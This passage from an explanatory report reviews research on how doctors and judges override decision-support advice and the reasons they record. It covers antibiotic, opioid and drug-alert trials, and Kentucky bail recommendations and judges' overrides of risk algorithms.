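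The researchers used the same hypothetical case as in their earlier work, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The 53 per cent is close to the 56 per cent who had sided against a radiologist without AI. Comparisons between separate experiments are rough, but a second reading may remove most of the extra blame for overriding a correct flag. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether a second reading would also help when the AI misses the problem.

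A log could provide evidence of two readings if it recorded the radiologist's first answer before the radiologist saw the AI output. But a second reading takes longer, and Bernstein says each radiology practice will have to weigh the extra time against the lower risk of blame.

Lawton and colleagues propose that AI tools should give doctors information but no recommendations until product liability law covers AI better. The doctors in their mock consultations generally preferred this version, which would leave them with no recommendation to override.

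Removing the AI's recommendation and showing only information might make the tool less useful. In Mastrianni and colleagues' experiment, information and recommendations together raised the odds of a correct decision by 80 per cent compared with no AI. Information alone raised them by 26 per cent, but neither that increase nor the difference between the two displays was statistically significant. Removing the recommendation would also not eliminate all the blame, because someone reading the record later could still fault a doctor for ignoring an abnormal blood pressure that the display had highlighted.

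## Prescribers asked to write a justification in the patient's record

Researchers in several American trials have also tested whether a record changes how doctors treat real patients, by changing what went into the patients' records and counting prescriptions and tests. The software in these trials used fixed rules, not AI, but like Dr Hall's log, it prompted users for a reason when they went against its advice.

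### A written reason for an antibiotic

Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) ran the best-known of these trials, *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, with 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. For 18 months they tried to reduce antibiotic prescriptions for adults with colds, bronchitis or flu. Viruses cause most of these infections, and antibiotics don't work against viruses.

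The researchers randomly assigned each practice to one or more of three interventions, or to none. In the "accountable justification" group, software prompted any clinician who ordered an antibiotic for one of these illnesses to type a reason. In an earlier pilot described in the review *How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours*, the prompt summarised the guideline and warned that other clinicians would be able to read the reason in the patient's record. If the clinician left the box empty, the software wrote "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". If the clinician cancelled the order, the software added nothing.

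In the "suggested alternatives" group, the software listed treatments other than antibiotics but did not ask clinicians to justify prescribing antibiotics. In the "peer comparison" group, clinicians received a monthly email comparing their rate of inappropriate prescribing with the rates of the best performers. Everyone, including the control group, received education about the guidelines.

| | Visits with an antibiotic, start | Month 18 | Change compared with control, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
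|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | −7.0 (−9.1 to −2.9) |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | −5.2 (−6.9 to −1.6) |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | −5.0 (−7.8 to 0.1) |

Accountable justification therefore prevented about 70 unnecessary prescriptions per 1,000 visits, beyond the fall in the control group. The control group's rate fell by 11 percentage points, perhaps because the clinicians had volunteered and knew that researchers were counting their prescriptions. A hospital that added a reason field and only compared overrides before and after could conclude that the prompt was more than twice as effective as it was.

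The effects of accountable justification and peer comparison were statistically significant, and the effect of suggested alternatives was not. But the estimates for peer comparison and suggested alternatives were almost the same, so the trial is weak evidence that social pressure works better than a list of other treatments. The pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (2016), found no significant effect from any of the three interventions on prescribing for these illnesses. The prescribing rate in the pilot fell from 24.7 to 5.2 per cent across all clinicians, which left little room for one group to do better than another.

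### Reputation, reminders and effort

The trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, argues that education may do little if clinicians already know the guidelines. A doctor might know that an antibiotic won't cure a cold and prescribe one anyway because the patient expects it. On this account, the prompt works because doctors care about their professional reputation and would be embarrassed for colleagues to read "patient wanted it" or the software's note that no justification was given.

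The guideline appeared beside the box, so clinicians knew their audience's views. Tetlock's experiments predict conformity more than careful reasoning in that situation. The prompt also appeared only after the clinician had ordered the drug, and people tend to defend choices they have already made. But clinicians who had seen the prompt a few times could expect it before they decided, so some of the reduction may have come from antibiotics they never tried to order.

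The antibiotic trial can't show that reputation was the cause, because the prompt also reminded clinicians of the guideline and made prescribing more work. Beck and colleagues' experiment on emissions data found that extra typing alone makes people correct an AI less often.

Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians*, tested the effect of requiring a written reason separately from the effect of a reminder. Their trial covered 22,616 patients with new pain at 48 practices. All the clinicians, including the control group, saw a guideline when they ordered an opioid painkiller. At half of the practices, clinicians also had to type a reason, which colleagues could see.

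The odds of an opioid prescription were 26 per cent lower when clinicians had to give a reason, but the confidence interval ran from 54 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The trial therefore neither confirms nor rules out a useful effect. Clinicians prescribed opioids to only 3.1 per cent of patients, although earlier data had suggested 15 to 20 per cent, so there were few prescriptions to prevent.

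Unlike the antibiotic prompt, the opioid prompt also did not note in the record when a clinician gave no justification, because committees that oversaw the health systems' software had asked the researchers to leave this out. Leaving the box empty was therefore less embarrassing, which might have weakened the prompt's effect.

The odds of opioid prescribing were significantly lower, by 40 per cent, at practices that received peer comparison, but they were already 40 per cent lower in the months before the researchers sent any emails. Clinicians may have changed their habits because they knew the emails were coming, or these practices may have prescribed less from the start. Kraemer and colleagues lacked reliable earlier data to check these explanations.

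After the opioid guideline appeared, clinicians still went ahead with 394 of 447 orders across all the groups. The researchers suspect that most had already considered the alternatives, so any deterrent effect probably came earlier.

### Fewer tests, or better paperwork

Some clinicians may respond to a field that asks for a reason by improving their records instead of their decisions. Persell, Petito and colleagues ran an 18-month trial with 371 clinicians at 60 practices (*Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability*, 2024). All the practices received education about three kinds of unnecessary care, and half also received alerts.

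One alert appeared when a clinician ordered a PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer, for a man aged 76 or over. According to HealthDay's *Doctor 'Alert' Warnings Helped One Health System Reduce Unnecessary Tests*, the alert warned that without a justification, "the unnecessary test will be noted on the health record". A similar alert covered urine tests for older women. Any reason the clinician typed appeared in the patient's chart under "Testing Justification". If the clinician left the box empty, the chart showed "No justification given".

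| | Alerts, before → after | Education only, before → after | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSA tests per 100 men | 32.0 → 28.5 | 28.2 → 32.4 | −8.7 |
| Urine tests without a recorded reason, per 100 women tested | 33.7 → 24.2 | 27.3 → 24.9 | −5.5 |
| Overtreated diabetes per 100 patients | 20.0 → 16.7 | 15.9 → 15.9 | −1.4 |

The urine test figure counts only women whose records contained no specific reason for the test. Persell and colleagues acknowledge that a doctor could improve it by ordering the same test and adding a diagnosis such as painful urination, without changing the patient's care. The total number of urinalyses also fell, by about 1 per 100 women, so some of the change was probably real.

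A decision log has the same weakness if a manager counts unexplained overrides. Suppose Hall overrides the AI 40 times a month and explains 10 of those overrides. If Hall starts explaining 35, the number of unexplained overrides falls from 30 to 5, even though every patient receives the same care.

The diabetes alert warned of overtreatment but did not ask for a reason, and it had the smallest effect. This fits the idea that writing a reason matters. But the researchers did not randomly choose which alerts had a reason field, and the effect may also have been smaller because taking a patient off a familiar drug is harder than not ordering a test.

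The diabetes alert may also have made some doctors too cautious. Among patients whose blood sugar had been tightly controlled, about 0.5 more per 100 went on to have very high levels in the practices with alerts than in the other practices. Following a sensible guideline can still harm some patients, and researchers who count only departures from it would miss that harm.

### After the prompts stopped

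When the antibiotic trial ended, the researchers switched off the prompts and emails and followed prescribing for another year. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports the results, which Linder and colleagues published in 2017. The starting rates differ slightly from those in the earlier table.

| | Visits with an antibiotic, end of trial | One year later |
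|---|---|---|
| Control | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Accountable justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% |

The accountable justification group's advantage over control shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6 within a year. Only the peer comparison group still did significantly better than control.

Linder and colleagues suggest that clinicians quickly noticed when the prompts disappeared, whereas peer comparison may have made careful prescribing part of how clinicians saw themselves. The relapse also suggests that clinicians learned little of lasting use from writing justifications. In laboratory studies, too, having to justify decisions often failed to improve judgment. But the relapse does not prove that concern for reputation caused the original effect, because clinicians had lost a reminder as well as an audience for their reasons.

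HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025) reports that after the alerts stopped in the later trial of unnecessary tests, the effect on PSA tests did not last, but the effect on urine tests did. Both alerts had asked for a reason, so the reason field alone can't explain why only one effect lasted. An organisation that relies on alerts asking for a visible reason should probably expect to keep them switched on.

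### Empty and inaccurate reasons in drug-safety alerts

Hospitals have used reason fields for much longer in software that warns about drug allergies, doses and dangerous combinations. Doctors override most of these warnings, and the reasons they leave are often of little use to anyone reading the log.

Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, counted 4.4 million alerts over two and a half years at two hospitals in Riyadh. Doctors overrode 95.2 per cent of them. To override an alert, they had to choose a reason from a menu that included "no overridden reason selected".

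| Reason recorded | Share of overrides |
|---|---|
| "Physician approved override" | 43.3% |
| "No overridden reason selected" | 37.7% |
| Other menu options | 18.7% |
| Typed reason | 0.3% |

The entry "Physician approved override" adds nothing to what the log already shows. Of the entries doctors typed, 68 per cent were nonsense, such as "CCCC".

Most of the overrides may still have been sensible. Pharmacists checked 307 of them and judged 79 per cent appropriate. Four-fifths of all the alerts warned of duplicate drugs, and some of these were clearly unhelpful. For example, a doctor prescribing 9 milligrams of warfarin, which prevents blood clots, had to combine tablets of different strengths, and the software could treat each tablet as a duplicate.

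The pharmacists found more mistakes among overridden allergy alerts. For warnings about new drug allergies, for example, they judged only 16 of 37 overrides appropriate. The reason field was little help in finding these mistakes because a doctor could use the same stock phrase for a harmless duplicate and a dangerous allergy.

Doctors may still give inaccurate reasons when a menu offers more specific ones. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes another hospital, where doctors overrode 92 per cent of warnings about drug combinations. They gave no reason for 13 per cent of these overrides and promised to monitor the patient for another 33 per cent. The 2020 review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* also lists monitoring among the most common reasons.

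Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, checked whether doctors kept such promises. They studied 36 primary care practices linked to two Boston hospitals, where experts had already removed many unimportant alerts. Clinicians still overrode 60 per cent of warnings about drug combinations likely to cause serious injury. The researchers examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often and judged 338 appropriate.

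In 121 of the appropriate overrides, the clinician had selected "Will monitor as recommended", but the patients' records showed that the monitoring was done in only 43 of them. When clinicians had promised to adjust the dose, the records showed that they did so in 21 of 35 cases.

These clinicians may have meant to monitor the patient and then forgotten. A supervisor who trusted the log would still believe this was happening when nobody had ordered the test. A hospital could prevent this by having the software order the test automatically when the doctor selects that reason.

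A clinician who leaves the reason blank may still have decided carefully. In 80 overrides, the clinician chose "Other" and typed nothing. Slight and colleagues found a possible reason elsewhere in the patient's notes for 70 of them. Often the patient had taken both drugs before.

### A near-mandatory stop

A hospital can make warnings harder to override if doctors dismiss them too easily. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial of this approach at two Philadelphia hospitals. Strom, Schinnar and their colleagues had published the trial in 2010. The alert concerned warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding from warfarin much more likely.

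The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 resident doctors and nurse practitioners to the new alert or to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned to warn them. The alert blocked the order with a message that the combination was prohibited unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. Clinicians could get past the block by calling the pharmacy or by entering one accepted reason, to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. They used that reason only seven times.

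The alert appeared 194 times. In 57 per cent of cases the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5 per cent of similar cases in the control group. The effect weakened after the first three months but had not disappeared by the end.

The researchers also looked for patients who had needed the blocked drug. They found four:

- one waited three days for the antibiotic
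- one, who was critically ill, did not receive it to prevent an infection
- one waited a day for warfarin
- one waited three days for warfarin

The ethics board stopped the trial early because of these cases, although the researchers found no infection or blood clot caused by the delays. Before the trial, the board had been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical.

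The alerts involved only 52 patients in the intervention group, so about one in 13 of them had a delayed or missed treatment. The alert may also have prevented bleeding in others. Strom and Schinnar say it isn't clear whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

The trial's measure of success was seriously flawed for judging disagreement, because it counted leaving the drug unordered for ten minutes as the desired response even if the patient needed the drug. A doctor who wrongly obeyed the alert therefore scored better than one who was right to phone the pharmacist.

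### Why a reason field works in one place and fails in another

The studies differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but four differences probably matter.

The most obvious difference is how often the software interrupts. Doctors treating hospital inpatients in Riyadh faced more than three alerts for every drug they ordered, too many for anyone to write a thoughtful reason for each. The antibiotic prompt was much rarer. In the year after the trial, its 248 clinicians had 7,489 relevant visits, or about 30 each. At the original prescribing rate of 23 per cent, each clinician would have seen about seven prompts that year.

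Alert frequency does not fully explain why recorded reasons are unreliable, however. The serious alerts in Boston averaged only about five a year for each of the 1,718 prescribers, yet many of the reasons they recorded were unreliable. These clinicians also saw other kinds of alerts, though, and may have learned to click through all of them.

The prompts also differed in who might read the reasons. The antibiotic prompt told clinicians that colleagues would see what they wrote, and it put an embarrassing sentence in the record if they wrote nothing. In Boston and Riyadh, clinicians could clear the screen with a stock phrase. None of these studies measured how often colleagues read the reasons. Clinicians may respond for a while because colleagues might read what they write, but they might stop if no one ever mentions it.

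The quality of the advice also matters, because a doctor who has seen hundreds of pointless duplicate warnings has good reason to doubt the next one. Even accurate warnings can have exceptions. Two drugs that interact may still be the best treatment if the doctor monitors the patient, whereas there is rarely a good reason to give an antibiotic for a cold.

How often following the advice is right determines whether discouraging overrides helps patients. Suppose that 95 of 100 antibiotic orders are unnecessary, and that a reason field halves the orders without distinguishing good ones from bad. It prevents about 48 unnecessary prescriptions and two or three useful ones. If the same thing happened to the 496 overrides in Boston, it would prevent

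158 ÷ 2 = 79 inappropriate overrides, and
338 ÷ 2 = 169 appropriate ones.

Patients would then benefit only if an inappropriate override caused, on average, more than twice as much harm as preventing an appropriate one. That is possible, since some of these combinations can cause serious injury, but a net benefit is much less certain here than for antibiotics.

The success of accountable justification is weak evidence about whether people would reject bad advice from an AI. Meeker and colleagues chose illnesses for which the guideline was nearly always right, and counted every departure from it as inappropriate. A prompt that discouraged good and bad departures equally would have produced almost the same result.

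### Justifications triggered by machine learning

*Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* (Gellad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a current trial that combines written justifications with a machine-learning system. The system uses patients' health records to predict who is at risk of an opioid overdose in the next three months. The researchers planned to divide 181 primary care practices into three groups. One provides usual care, one sees a flag on high-risk patients, and one sees the flag and additional prompts.

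Some of these prompts ask for a written reason when a clinician starts a high-risk patient on an opioid, orders a high dose, or combines an opioid with a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative. A separate prompt suggests naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses. In May 2025, the researchers finished enrolling 798 patients for the main analysis, and they expect results by mid-2027.

Comparing the flag alone with the flag plus prompts will show what the prompts add to a machine's prediction. It won't isolate the effect of the written justification, because the same group also receives the naloxone prompt. Clinicians also have a reason to write something even if it is uninformative, because the request returns at the next relevant visit if they dismiss it, but does not return for three months if they enter a justification.

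The main outcome is a score from 0 to 3, with a point each for having naloxone, avoiding a high opioid dose and not combining the opioid with a benzodiazepine. Gellad and colleagues chose these practices because earlier research links them to fewer overdoses. But the score falls when a clinician correctly decides that the system has overestimated a patient's risk and prescribes a high dose for severe pain. The score therefore can't show whether written reasons help clinicians recognise the system's mistakes.

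## Kentucky judges given a recommendation they could cite

The prescribing trials mostly made it more awkward for doctors to go against advice. Advice can also make a decision safer for the person making it, because someone who follows it can cite it if things go wrong. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, looked for this effect among Kentucky judges who decide whether defendants must pay money bail, a deposit for release from jail before trial. The judges could already get an algorithm's prediction of each defendant's risk. In June 2011, a state law added a recommendation about how to act on that prediction.

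### The phone call and the new law

Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, a court employee called a pretrial officer phoned a judge, who decided on bail in a few minutes. The officer had already scored the defendant on 12 yes-or-no questions. For example, a case still pending from an earlier charge added seven points, and an earlier conviction for a misdemeanour, a less serious crime, added two. The officer told the judge whether the score meant a low, moderate or high risk of misconduct (a new arrest or a failure to appear in court), but not the score itself.

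| Risk level | Score | Recommendation before June 2011 | Recommendation from June 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–5 | None | Release without money bail |
| Moderate | 6–13 | None | Release without money bail |
| High | 14–24 | None | None |

Judges could still demand money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants if they gave the officer a reason, and a phrase as short as "flight risk" was enough. Dr Hall's log also requires a reason only for an override. The court data do not include what judges said on the phone, so Albright could not examine their reasons.

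The law did not change how officers calculated the scores. If a recommendation affects judges only by giving them information about the defendant, judges who already knew the risk level should have kept making the same decisions.

### Before and after the law

Albright analysed about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. About 90 per cent of the defendants were low or moderate risk, but before the law, judges released defendants without money bail in only 32 per cent of cases, so the legislature was asking for a large change. To match existing practice, it would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4.

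The first analysis compared how decisions changed for low- and moderate-risk defendants and for high-risk defendants. High-risk defendants had no recommendation before or after the law, so the change in their group shows what would probably have happened without one. Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points more among low- and moderate-risk defendants, which is about half of that group's starting rate of 31 per cent.

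The second analysis compared defendants on either side of the cut-off. A defendant with 13 points is slightly less risky than one with 14, but only the first gets a recommendation for release. The judge also hears "moderate" for 13 points and "high" for 14, and defendants with 14 points are more likely to have a conviction for a serious crime. These two differences existed before the law too, so Albright subtracted the gap between the two groups before the law from the gap after it.

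| | Extra releases without money bail just below the cut-off |
|---|---|
| Before the law | 6.5 points |
| After the law | 12.7 points |
| Difference | 6.2 points |

Judges released 16 per cent of defendants with 14 points without money bail, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40 per cent.

Some of that increase may have come from judges who started hearing the risk level only when the law made it a compulsory part of the phone call. Albright estimated how often judges had already used it by looking at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. The ratio of the two, 0.80, suggests that judges had used the risk level in about 80 per cent of cases before the law.

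In the other 20 per cent, hearing "moderate" instead of "high" could have added at most 8.1 points. The smallest effect left for the recommendation itself is therefore

6.2 − 0.20 × 8.1 ≈ 4.6 points.

This calculation gives the estimate of 30 to 40 per cent for defendants near the cut-off. The true uncertainty is larger, because the calculation treats each estimate it uses as exact. Albright had less than three months of data from before the law, and the change from 7.9 to 9.9 points was not statistically significant.

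A simpler and more convincing check uses the 7 per cent of cases in which the charge was a misdemeanour and the defendant scored zero. Judges could see without an algorithm that these defendants were low risk. Their rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent, so the recommendation must have done more than inform judges about risk.

The law ran to about 150 pages and made other changes, such as requiring police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. Albright left those offences out so that a change in who was in jail would not distort the results.

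Similar effects have appeared elsewhere. Albright cites a study by Hausman in which US immigration officers released half as many people after their software stopped recommending release, although the software's risk predictions changed at the same time. Bushway and colleagues found that when officials miscalculated the recommended sentence, the mistakes affected the sentences that judges gave, so a recommendation can influence a decision even when it is wrong.

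### A decision rule based on blame

Albright suggests that the recommendation reduced the blame judges expected. A release looks like a mistake if the defendant then commits a crime, but if the judge sets bail the defendant can't pay, nobody will ever know whether that person would have behaved well. After the law, a judge criticised for a release could answer that the state had recommended it. Albright told McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, that some of the blame may go to the legislature.

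In Albright's model, a judge sets money bail when

P(detention) × cost of detention < P(misconduct) × cost of blame.

P(detention) is the probability that the defendant stays in jail because they can't pay. P(misconduct) is the probability that the defendant commits misconduct if the judge releases them without money bail. The judge bears both costs. The model assumes that nobody blames a judge who demanded bail if the defendant pays and then misbehaves, because the judge was right to be strict.

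Suppose that the probability of detention is 0.5, its cost is 1 and the cost of blame is 5. The judge sets money bail if the risk of misconduct is above

(0.5 × 1) ÷ 5 = 10%.

If the recommendation cuts the cost of blame to 3, the threshold rises to

(0.5 × 1) ÷ 3 ≈ 17%.

These numbers are invented, but they show how a judge could treat the same defendant differently without changing their mind about the risk. For a defendant with a 13 per cent risk of misconduct, the expected costs to the judge are:

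| | Money bail | Release without money bail |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.50 | 0.13 × 5 = 0.65 |
| Release recommended | 0.50 | 0.13 × 3 = 0.39 |

The judge picks the cheaper option, which is money bail without the recommendation and release with it.

A recommendation to detain could have the opposite effect. If releasing someone against advice raised the weight of blame from 5 to 7, the threshold for detention would fall to about 7 per cent. Albright mentions a district attorney in Milwaukee who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed people. Critics said, among other things, that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. Some doctors fear similar criticism when they override an AI.

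### An illustration of what a log could add

The following examples use the same invented numbers, and nobody has tested them on judges. Suppose that a chief judge starts counting overrides, and that each one costs the judge who made it 0.1, whatever happens to the defendant. In Kentucky, an override means demanding money bail from someone the state recommends releasing. The threshold would rise again, from 17 per cent to

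(0.5 × 1 + 0.1) ÷ 3 = 20%.

A defendant with an 18 per cent risk would now go free, although the judge would have demanded bail without the log.

If the chief judge instead criticised only overrides that turned out badly, the log would have almost no effect in Kentucky. A defendant who stays in jail can't miss a court date or commit a crime outside, so needless detention would never appear in the log as a mistake. If the algorithm recommended detention, the same policy could have a large effect, because the log would show every release that ended in a crime.

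McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, built a model around this second kind of penalty. They suggest that fear of audits or backlash could cause it, but also that people may simply feel a loss more strongly when they went against advice. When the algorithm recommends jail, a judge in their model releases a defendant only if the risk is no higher than

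cost of needless jail ÷ (cost of needless jail + cost of a harmful release + extra penalty).

Suppose a judge gives needless jail a weight of 1 and a harmful release a weight of 4. Without a penalty, the judge would jail defendants whose risk is above 1 ÷ 5, or 20 per cent. An extra penalty of 5 for a harmful release lowers that threshold to 1 ÷ 10, or 10 per cent. If the judge puts a defendant's risk at 15 per cent after considering everything, including what the algorithm's recommendation suggests, the penalty would lead them to jail someone they would otherwise have released.

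Judges who follow a recommendation only to avoid a penalty for going against it are deciding defensively, and they disregard whatever they learned in court that the algorithm didn't know. McLaughlin and Spiess show that an algorithm can sometimes improve decisions by making no recommendation when it is unsure, because the judge then has nothing to go against. Their model assumes the penalty, so it is not evidence that judges fear one.

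### Other explanations for the Kentucky result

Albright did not measure blame. In another version of the abstract, on the Minneapolis Fed's website, Albright is more cautious, writing only that the results are consistent with recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions".

Judges may have changed their decisions out of respect for the legislature. The law told them that elected representatives wanted fewer people in jail, which might have made needless detention seem worse. If the cost of detention rises from 1 to 1.67 and the cost of blame stays at 5, the threshold becomes

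(0.5 × 1.67) ÷ 5 ≈ 17%.

This is the same threshold as before, so the number of releases alone can't show whether judges felt safer or had come to agree with the policy.

A default effect is also possible. People often stay with the option that applies unless they object, and after the law took effect, that option was release. A judge with a few minutes for each call might accept it without thinking about blame. This could also explain the rise among defendants with no risk factors.

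The effort of giving a reason probably matters less. In the invented example, the effort alone would have to count for 0.33, two-thirds of the expected cost of detention, to raise the threshold from 10 to 17 per cent. That seems high for saying two words. But the judge also has to find a reason that another person will hear, and "flight risk" is hard to say credibly about someone who has never missed a court date. Some judges may have found that they had no good reason to demand bail, which would be an improvement in judgment. Albright's results can't separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of having to give a reason, because both began at the same time. The study also didn't vary whether anyone recorded departures from the recommendation.

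Many judges did not take the protection that the recommendation offered. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the median Kentucky judge released only 37 per cent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, and so went against the recommendation about two-thirds of the time. Some judges followed it in more than 70 per cent of cases and others almost never did.

The law also had less effect on who stayed in jail than on who had to pay bail. The Intercept (2020) reports a 13-point rise in releases without bail in the months after the change. But according to Stevenson and Doleac, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who were released before trial, with or without paying, rose only from 63 to 67 per cent. Within a couple of years it had fallen below its old level. Presumably, many of the people who no longer had to pay would have paid and been released anyway. In a wider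 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

### Whether the public blames judges less

If recommendations protect judges, the public should blame a judge less for a mistake when an algorithm recommended it. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested this with representative samples of Americans. Participants read about a judge who gave a repeat drunk driver probation instead of prison. The driver then killed a pedestrian. An algorithm had recommended probation in some versions and prison in others.

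In the first experiment, with about 2,800 people, participants blamed the judge slightly more when an algorithm had made a recommendation. On a 100-point scale, blame was 9 points higher if the judge had agreed with the algorithm and 6 points higher if the judge had disagreed, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, with 1,423 people, participants did not blame the judge significantly more or less in either case than when the judge decided alone.

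Some participants seem to have felt that a judge who agreed with the algorithm had given up a decision the judge should have made. Participants with the most trust in experts blamed the judge more for disagreeing. Mock jurors, by contrast, were much harder on a radiologist who overrode a correct AI, perhaps because the brain bleed was visible on the scan, while nobody could know in advance that the driver would reoffend.

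*The algorithm let them do it the algorithm helped them do it* reports a different result for decisions that looked biased, in scenarios that included courts. Participants held the human decision-maker less responsible if an AI had given advice, by about as much as if a human had given it.

Ozer and colleagues' results weaken the case that recommendations protect judges, but they don't rule out fear of blame as the cause in Kentucky, because judges may expect protection they would not get. The Kentucky recommendation also came from the legislature, which is probably easier to cite than a company's software.

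### Judges facing an election

Elections offer a more direct test of whether fear of blame makes judges follow an algorithm, because voters can remove a judge from office. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) compared judges who were up for re-election in competitive partisan races with judges who were not. The data covered 38,953 bail hearings and 55 judges, 17 of whom faced re-election in 2017.

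Just before the election, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. The algorithm had not temporarily become more accurate, so the most likely explanation is that the judges were protecting their jobs.

This may reflect ordinary harshness before an election as well as conformity with the algorithm. Stevenson and Doleac cite earlier research showing that judges tend to sentence more harshly as re-election approaches, because voters generally favour harsher sentences. A recommendation to detain therefore matched what judges knew voters wanted. If the algorithm had recommended releasing the same people, an election might have led judges to override it more often.

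Angelova and colleagues found little change in misconduct and concluded that this kind of scrutiny does not lead to more effective use of algorithms. However, an effect on misconduct would have been hard to detect. The algorithm recommended detention for about 200 in every 1,000 defendants. If judges detained 20 more of these people before the election, and 30 per cent of those 20 would have committed misconduct, this would prevent only six cases of misconduct per 1,000 defendants and keep 14 people in jail who would not have committed any.

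### Judges who ignored a risk tool

A recommendation gives judges little protection if they don't know it exists. In 2020, Pennsylvania told its criminal courts to start using a tool that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime. Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 judges and other court officials for *Ghosting the Machine* and found that the judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool. Some did not know where its recommendations would appear.

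After years of public criticism, the state had removed the risk scores from what judges saw. For low- and high-risk offenders, the tool only suggested ordering more information, usually a background report. Many judges found these reports unhelpful, and a report could take 60 days. Some judges also worried about racial bias or about losing their discretion, and one told Pruss, "I was elected to be a judge, not a robot". But Pruss concludes that distrust of technology was not the main reason, since most of the judges wanted more data at sentencing.

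The Pennsylvania tool left the judge's decision rule almost unchanged. It did not recommend a sentence that the judge could cite after a bad outcome, and judges could ignore it without telling anyone. In Kentucky, a judge who departed from the recommendation had to say something to the officer on the phone. This might explain part of the contrast between the two states, but they also asked judges to do very different things.

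Pruss also describes earlier studies in which police officers and legal professionals resisted algorithms because they feared managers would use the algorithms to monitor their work. A log could therefore make some people less willing to use a tool.

### How good judges' overrides are

Whether judges should follow recommendations more often depends on how well they override them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), using data on 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain.

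A judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, even if the judge chooses well. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 of 100 defendants, the researchers asked how much misconduct there would have been if the judge had instead released the 80 with the lowest risk scores.

Some of those 80 had stayed in jail, so nobody knew what they would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could use results from judges who released nearly everyone with low scores to estimate how the people jailed by stricter judges would have behaved.

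They found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Nearly 70 per cent made overrides that were no better than random. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent, compared with following the algorithm's ranking at the same release rate.

The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while less skilled judges put more weight on characteristics such as race. Less skilled judges were also more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing the case of another defendant who had been released and then arrested for a serious violent crime. That could reflect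 poor reasoning or fear of being the next judge to make such a mistake.

If a log made all the judges follow the algorithm's ranking more closely, misconduct would probably fall on average, but the court would lose the overrides that improve on the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues measured only misconduct, the only thing local law allows these judges to consider. Their results don't show whether the algorithm's threshold for recommending detention is right.

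That threshold is a policy choice, and it determines how conformity affects defendants. In Kentucky, following the recommendation meant fewer people had to pay bail. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a randomised trial of another bail tool, the judge departed from the recommendation in just over 30 per cent of cases. The recommendations tended to be harsher than the judge's decisions, so more agreement would have meant stricter bail.

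A court may not be able to tell from its log which judges override well enough to be given more freedom. Angelova and colleagues had more than three years of data, but they warn that their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise for this. The judges averaged about 610 cases each, which at an override rate of 18 per cent means only about 110 overrides.

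## Tennis umpires whose calls a machine could overturn

Unlike Kentucky's judges, who heard a recommendation before they decided on bail, tennis umpires made their calls without a machine's help. From 2006, players could challenge a call and have a ball-tracking system called Hawk-Eye check it in front of the crowd. Umpires couldn't protect themselves by agreeing with Hawk-Eye, because they didn't know its answer beforehand. Their case therefore shows how people react to the possibility of being corrected when they have no advice to follow.

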